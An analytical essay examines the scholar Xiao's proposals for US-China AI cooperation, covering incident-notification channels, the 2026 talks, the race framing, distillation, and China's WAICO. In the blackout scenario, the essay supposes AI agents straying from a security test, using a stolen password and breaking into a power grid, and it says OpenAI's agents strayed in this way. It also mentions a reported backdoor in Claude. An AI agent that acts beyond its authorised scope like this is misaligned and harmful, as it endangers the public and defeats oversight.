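Even a simple communication link can be valuable. In a publication by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting writes that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans took almost twelve hours to decode one crucial letter from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and first used it formally during the Middle East war of 1967. Dong says the line resolved none of their conflicts, but at several dangerous moments it gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react.

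Kennedy and Khrushchev, however, commanded the forces they were writing about. An official who answers an emergency call about AI may have to call a company before being able to give useful information. Contact points between governments do not close the gap Xiao describes, because it lies inside each country. Each government would also need a fast way to reach its own developers, and would probably have to require them by law to report. Xiao asks for "more systematic channels" between policymakers and experts, but does not say who would have to report what, or how quickly.

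She says the two governments should eventually tell each other about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Vulnerabilities may be the hardest to share, because a government that discloses a flaw gives up the chance to exploit it. She mentions a case where private notice might have helped. China's national vulnerability database publicly identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude.

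### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao describes an in-depth exchange on technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns, while Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the talks "shambolic". Sun does not mention any agreed measures, and more than two years passed before the next official exchange.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that in July, after the Beijing agreement of May 2026, former American officials argued that renewed talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to share little.

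Officials held the first exchange on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The setting was unusual for Xiao's agenda, since trade negotiators do not normally handle software failures. Meanwhile, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

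During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI failures or AI-enabled attacks. They also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The outcome resembles what Xiao had proposed less than a month earlier, but officials did not necessarily take the idea from her. The presidents had agreed to talks before she wrote the August article, and others, including Qi Haotian, had already suggested a channel for AI incidents.

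The official texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Beijing "in November". The White House also calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "artificial intelligence". This difference is harmless if both terms mean the same technology, but if American officials come to read theirs as covering only the most advanced models, the two sides may disagree about whether a failure in an ordinary industrial system should be discussed through the channel.

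Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should follow an alert. Xiao's contact points would require these details. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

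It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had announced a new AI dialogue by 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but the round was still pending on 17 November and no separate date had been announced. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional summit. On 20 November, Sputnik's Chinese service quoted Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together. Neither that statement nor Bessent's account of the meeting confirms that the dialogue took place, so no decision can be credited to it.

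Bessent reported an agreement between the presidents on military AI, which Xiao had left out of her August proposals. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of "major" military actions. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target on a routine patrol, while the second might not. Either version goes beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

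### No new sanctions before talks

In August Xiao criticized both governments, which she had not done in May. She said the United States wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. She also said China had called for substantive technical talks but had published no clear agenda or objectives, so the United States was shaping much of the discussion. The Chinese translation softens this second criticism by adding "to some extent".

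Her complaint about Beijing still applied after the September agreement. A foreign reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China was changing its position, since the new mechanism seemed to follow the narrower American approach, which focused on safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China supported a central role for the United Nations and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Before the November round, Bessent said the expected topics included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary mentioned only risks and benefits. Xi had been a little more specific in his September talks with Trump, saying that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua.

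Xiao thinks real progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence. In English, she writes that avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue" would help. The Chinese translation makes this a requirement for progress.

One objection is that Washington would have to concede more, because it imposes the sanctions and chip controls Xiao has in mind. Bessent defends the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so he would see a pause as a loss of security as well as a diplomatic courtesy. Xiao's criticisms are also unequal, because she wants Washington to change its policy and Beijing mainly to explain its own.

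She asks only to delay new controls, not to repeal existing ones. Her wording could also bind Beijing, which restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. A fair version would name the measures on both sides and set a fixed period, perhaps thirty days before each round. Without a fixed period, Beijing could object to almost any new control by citing the next meeting, and Washington could rush controls through just before the pause began.

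On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. The same day, when asked about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Beijing objected to "closed and exclusive" groups, according to China News Service. The presidents still met and, according to Bessent, reached their agreement on military AI. The new restrictions evidently did not prevent agreement on a general principle, but they may still discourage engineers and officials from sharing technical details, which is the kind of progress Xiao mainly wants.

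### A blackout and a short message

Suppose 300,000 homes in a Chinese province lose power, and engineers trace an intrusion in the grid's control network to servers rented by an American AI company. The US military may have ordered an attack, criminals may have taken over the servers, or the company's agents may have strayed from a security test, as OpenAI's agents did.

Washington could reply through the kind of channel Qi proposes in 肖 and colleagues, filling in his five items like this:

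| Part of the message | What Washington reports | How it helps Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Activity from 1:20 to 2:50 a.m. | Engineers can see which faults fit the incident |
| Sectors affected | Electricity, possibly water | Water companies know to check their systems |
| Confidence in attribution | High that test agents were involved, low on whether an outsider steered them | Investigators keep other suspects in view |
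| Signs of disguise | The agents used a maintenance contractor's stolen password | Investigators do not mistake the contractor for the attacker |
| Containment steps | The company has stopped the agents and supplied network addresses to block | Engineers can check whether the intrusion has ended |

The containment steps are probably the most persuasive part, because Beijing can check them. Suppose it begins by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. After an accident, Washington would admit it nine times in ten. After an attack, it would falsely claim an accident six times in ten. These numbers are invented, but with them the claim alone lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to 40%:

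0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

If the message also lets Chinese engineers shut the intruder out, and Washington would send it eight times in ten after an accident but only once in ten after an attack, the probability of an attack falls to about 11%. The effect would be smaller if an attacker had already done the damage it wanted and no longer needed access.

Even a truthful message could not settle who was to blame. The company might have been negligent, or someone might have steered its agents without its knowledge. Compensation and punishment would have to wait for an investigation, while Chinese leaders faced pressure to respond at once.

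A government must also recognize that it has a duty to send the message. If the intruder had been a Chinese open model that criminals were running on servers in a third country, perhaps neither government would have regarded the model as its own. Under the channel as Bessent described it, Washington and Beijing could each have waited for the other to call.

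## The AI race and global governance

Xiao thinks governments share less information about AI risks when they believe they are in a race. She criticized the framing of AI as a race at the Shanghai Forum, an annual conference at Fudan University, which published her remarks in May 2026 as *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance*. She also complained there that struggles for dominance have displaced dialogue in global AI governance, and her proposals for the United Nations build on that criticism.

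### Why Xiao rejects the race

Xiao argues that no country can control AI alone because it depends on supply chains, research and skilled people in many countries. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), an article for the website China-US Focus, she recalls that Chinese and American researchers attended the same conferences for much of the past decade. She credits these exchanges with early agreement on principles such as "meaningful human control".

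But a country can lead in AI without controlling all of it. It can also hold back a rival by controlling one thing the rival cannot easily replace, which is the idea behind American controls on advanced chips. Those controls have limits, according to analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). Kimi K3, unveiled by China's Moonshot AI in July 2026, comes close to the best American models. Xiao's premise makes a complete victory unlikely, but a lead may still be possible and worth having.

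She also argues that the risks cross borders, and singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and misuse by non-state actors. Criminals can attack an American hospital with a model built anywhere, so leading in AI does not protect a country from failures elsewhere. This is hard to dispute, although a country with better models may defend itself better.

Xiao argues mainly that the race narrative undermines safety by putting speed first and weakening the incentive to share information about risks. Xiao says it also turns technology controls into instruments of national security, creating a "technology hierarchy" that shuts some countries out. In a May 2026 text, CISS added that politicians find it hard to propose cooperation during a race without seeming to give up an advantage.

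Only this last effect clearly comes from the language. Developers who fear losing customers or contracts will hurry whether or not a president talks about a race. Chinese officials already prefer the language of cooperation, but Chinese companies do not seem to have slowed. If both governments took Xiao's advice to "de-emphasize competitive narratives", officials might find it easier to meet, but the commercial and military reasons to hurry would remain.

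### Her reading of America's AI Action Plan

Xiao takes most of her evidence from US policy. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025) discusses "Winning the Race", the plan that the White House released in July 2025. She notes that the Biden administration also wanted to keep the American lead, and that Trump differs mainly in his methods. The plan steers federal money away from states with restrictive AI rules, and promotes faster permits for data centres and wider military use of AI to preserve American superiority in that field. She attributes much of this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley, and says that the investor David Sacks played a central role in drafting the plan.

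The plan supports Xiao's claim about speed. In it, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", quoted in PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. But her reading is incomplete, because she says little about the third of the three pillars listed by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, international diplomacy and security.

She also omits the plan's call for American open-source models. The British think tank Chatham House, in *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), describes this as part of a strategy to challenge China's lead in open-source AI. In this case, rivalry gave Washington a reason to spread the technology more widely, contrary to the hierarchy Xiao expects.

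Xiao reported in her Foreign Policy article that the same administration was promoting evaluations of frontier models, so the race did not rule out safety measures.

### China competes too

China released its action plan three days after the American one, and Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts its collaborative tone with Washington's. The two countries' goals differ less than their tone. In 2017 China set out to become the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Another Chatham House comment, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), calls Beijing's approach "similarly competitive". Kyle Chan of Brookings says outright in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that the two countries are in a race.

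The United States and China are competing for real advantages. Better models can help a state find flaws in an enemy's software or plan military operations, and a country that fell far behind might have to accept its rival's rules. Xiao seems to accept this reasoning for China. In an April 2026 article on security and openness, she says China will need a comprehensive AI ecosystem, with its own data, computing power, models and applications, to become more resilient. An American official could give Washington the same advice for the same reason.

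One of her four steps, managed competition, takes account of the point that China competes too, because it lets both countries keep competing. Chan similarly writes in China Daily (2026) that the two can "compete vigorously" and still reduce shared risks, without broad trust.

By March 2026 Xiao had also stopped treating trust as a condition for cooperation. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (2025) she had called rebuilding trust "the only way out", and she repeated the point that November. In the March article she described strategic trust as unrealistic and proposed limited cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. This answers one of the main objections to her earlier argument.

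Managed competition leaves open what a government may do to stay ahead. Training a better model is clearly allowed, while sabotaging a rival's power grid is not. Export controls and restrictions on distillation fall between these cases. Washington regards export controls as protection, while Beijing regards them as containment.

### The dispute over distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model gains some of the original's abilities at much lower cost. The developer doesn't need the original's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds.

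In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of a campaign to buy or steal advanced AI. Xiao responded in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), which the South China Morning Post published on 22 April. Two days later, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments. An introduction to a reprint of her article cites a Reuters report that the cable was about alleged theft by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

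The allegations grew after the release of Kimi K3. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

Xiao had already hinted at a double standard in the April article. She says that distillation is common and legally ambiguous, and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. In her view, Washington has turned a technical and commercial dispute into a security issue, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are becoming "gatekeepers" that can raise barriers against rivals. Developing countries would then have to accept the terms of a few companies or spend years building their own systems.

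She calls the American beliefs influential "whether fully substantiated or not" and discusses their effects without saying whether the Chinese companies did what the Americans allege. Distillation is common, but a company may still lack permission to use it on a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company could break its contract with them even if distillation is legal.

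Xiao also does not discuss how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Blocking it could restore much of the American lead if it accounts for most of their recent progress, but if it accounts for only a little, Washington would gain less and the harm to openness that worries her would be harder to justify.

The dispute supports her claim that no country can keep AI to itself, since a company that sells access to a model also gives its rivals material to learn from. But it also explains why the leader wants restrictions. If an American company spends heavily on a new ability and a competitor can copy part of it cheaply, the American company has less reason to make the model widely available.

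Her case for openness is also in tension with her own list of risks. In April she treated American fears that distilled models could assist cyberattacks as part of the reframing. In the Shanghai remarks, she lists cybersecurity and misuse by non-state actors as two of the three main dangers. A university in Kenya and a criminal group can both use a model whose weights anyone can download, and the developer cannot withdraw it from either. Xiao wants a "sustainable balance" between security and openness, but she does not say which abilities, if any, developers should withhold.

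According to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, expects China to stay committed to open models "for now". If Beijing did restrict them on security grounds, Xiao's warning about security as a tool of exclusion would apply to China as well.

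### The AI divide and the United Nations

Xiao's concern for developing countries predates the distillation dispute. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. She discussed the subject that month in a CISS interview, *China's effort on bridging the Global AI Divide* (2024).

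Xiao also discusses the AI divide in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), which CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, first published and CISS reposted on 20 July. Citing a UN scientific panel, she writes that the divide is increasingly about who can shape the technology's future, as well as who has access to it. She blames the divide on export controls on chips, limits on access to computing power, and rules that keep data inside a country's borders, but does not mention that China has such data rules itself. She also writes that for many developing countries, uses of AI in health, farming and education are more pressing than debates about frontier models.

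Open models narrow only part of this divide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and running the model would take more memory. A country without such hardware would have to rent it, probably from a foreign company, and would still depend on the provider's terms.

Xiao wants governments to make the rules for AI mainly through the UN. In her April 2025 article, she asks Washington and Beijing to work within the UN framework and to explore "an authoritative organization to regulate behavior and protect actors". She points out that the two countries had already supported joint AI resolutions in the General Assembly. In the CGTN article, she argues that separate national rules could leave companies with conflicting standards and duplicated paperwork.

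Xiao does not say how the organization would enforce its rules. It would need a way to detect violations and penalize them. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Inspections would also conflict with national sovereignty, which China lists among the guiding principles of its 2025 plan, according to Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A body that collected incident reports and compared test methods would be more realistic and closer to her proposals for Washington and Beijing, but it could not regulate either government against its will.

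### How close Xiao is to Chinese policy

Xiao mostly repeats China's official positions on global governance. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already supported UN discussions on an international institution for AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI. The collection also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning against "reckless competition" among countries. According to Xiao, the Chinese side at the Geneva talks in May 2024 wanted the UN to lead and objected to American trade restrictions, while the Americans focused on safety risks and on China's alleged misuse of AI. She praises three Chinese initiatives in the CGTN article and criticizes none.

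Xiao is more independent of Beijing on relations with Washington. Xi has called for early warning and emergency response systems, but Xiao also proposes contact points and a joint technical working group, and she has faulted Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda. She also departs from Beijing, less obviously, on trust. In the March article, she explains that Chinese diplomats usually regard trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western diplomats think that rules and transparency can build it. She argues that AI is too unpredictable for the two countries to wait for trust. This in effect asks Beijing to relax its usual precondition, although she presents it as a consequence of the technology.

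AI Safety in China, a newsletter that summarized her views in May 2026, cautions that scholars like her do not speak for the government but help shape the debate inside China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that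 WAICO had 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC lists WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. None of them involves inspections or penalties, so WAICO is not the regulator that Xiao suggested in 2025.

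WAICO comes closer to Xiao's hopes for capacity-building, but so far on a small scale. At the conference where China launched it, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to the other 37 founding members, each would receive about 27 a year.

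China Economic Review, citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, however, expects WAICO and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to reinforce each other.

Any state may join WAICO, but SESEC's list of the first 37 members does not include the United States, Japan or any member of the European Union. In March, Xiao had criticized countries that make rules through alliances and leave others out. A November commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) likewise complains of fragmented rules and too little say for developing countries, and welcomes WAICO as a response. WAICO could well give those countries more say, but if it develops standards that Western governments do not accept, it will add to the fragmentation.

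Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, and that this has deepened their sense of rivalry between institutions. She does not say whether they are right. Li proposed WAICO several months before Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025, so it is unlikely to have begun as a response, though Beijing may still have come to see it as a counterweight. One segment of CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast Xiao hosted a week after the launch, was about whether Americans see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a public good.

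In its August assessment, Chatham House leans towards the first answer. It says that Beijing is courting developing countries for help in setting international norms, and that strong, cheap, open models make the offer attractive. It concludes that limits on foreign downloads would weaken China's appeal. It also argues that "human control" of AI, in China's usage, effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. If so, using the same phrase hides a difference in meaning, much as it did with "autonomous" in the two glossaries.

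The assessment describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Its claims about China's motives are better supported, but a government seeking influence can still provide something useful, and a country that gains trained engineers and a free model may not mind why Beijing offered them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. If the Council adopted a standard that Beijing had opposed, that would be some evidence of pluralism.
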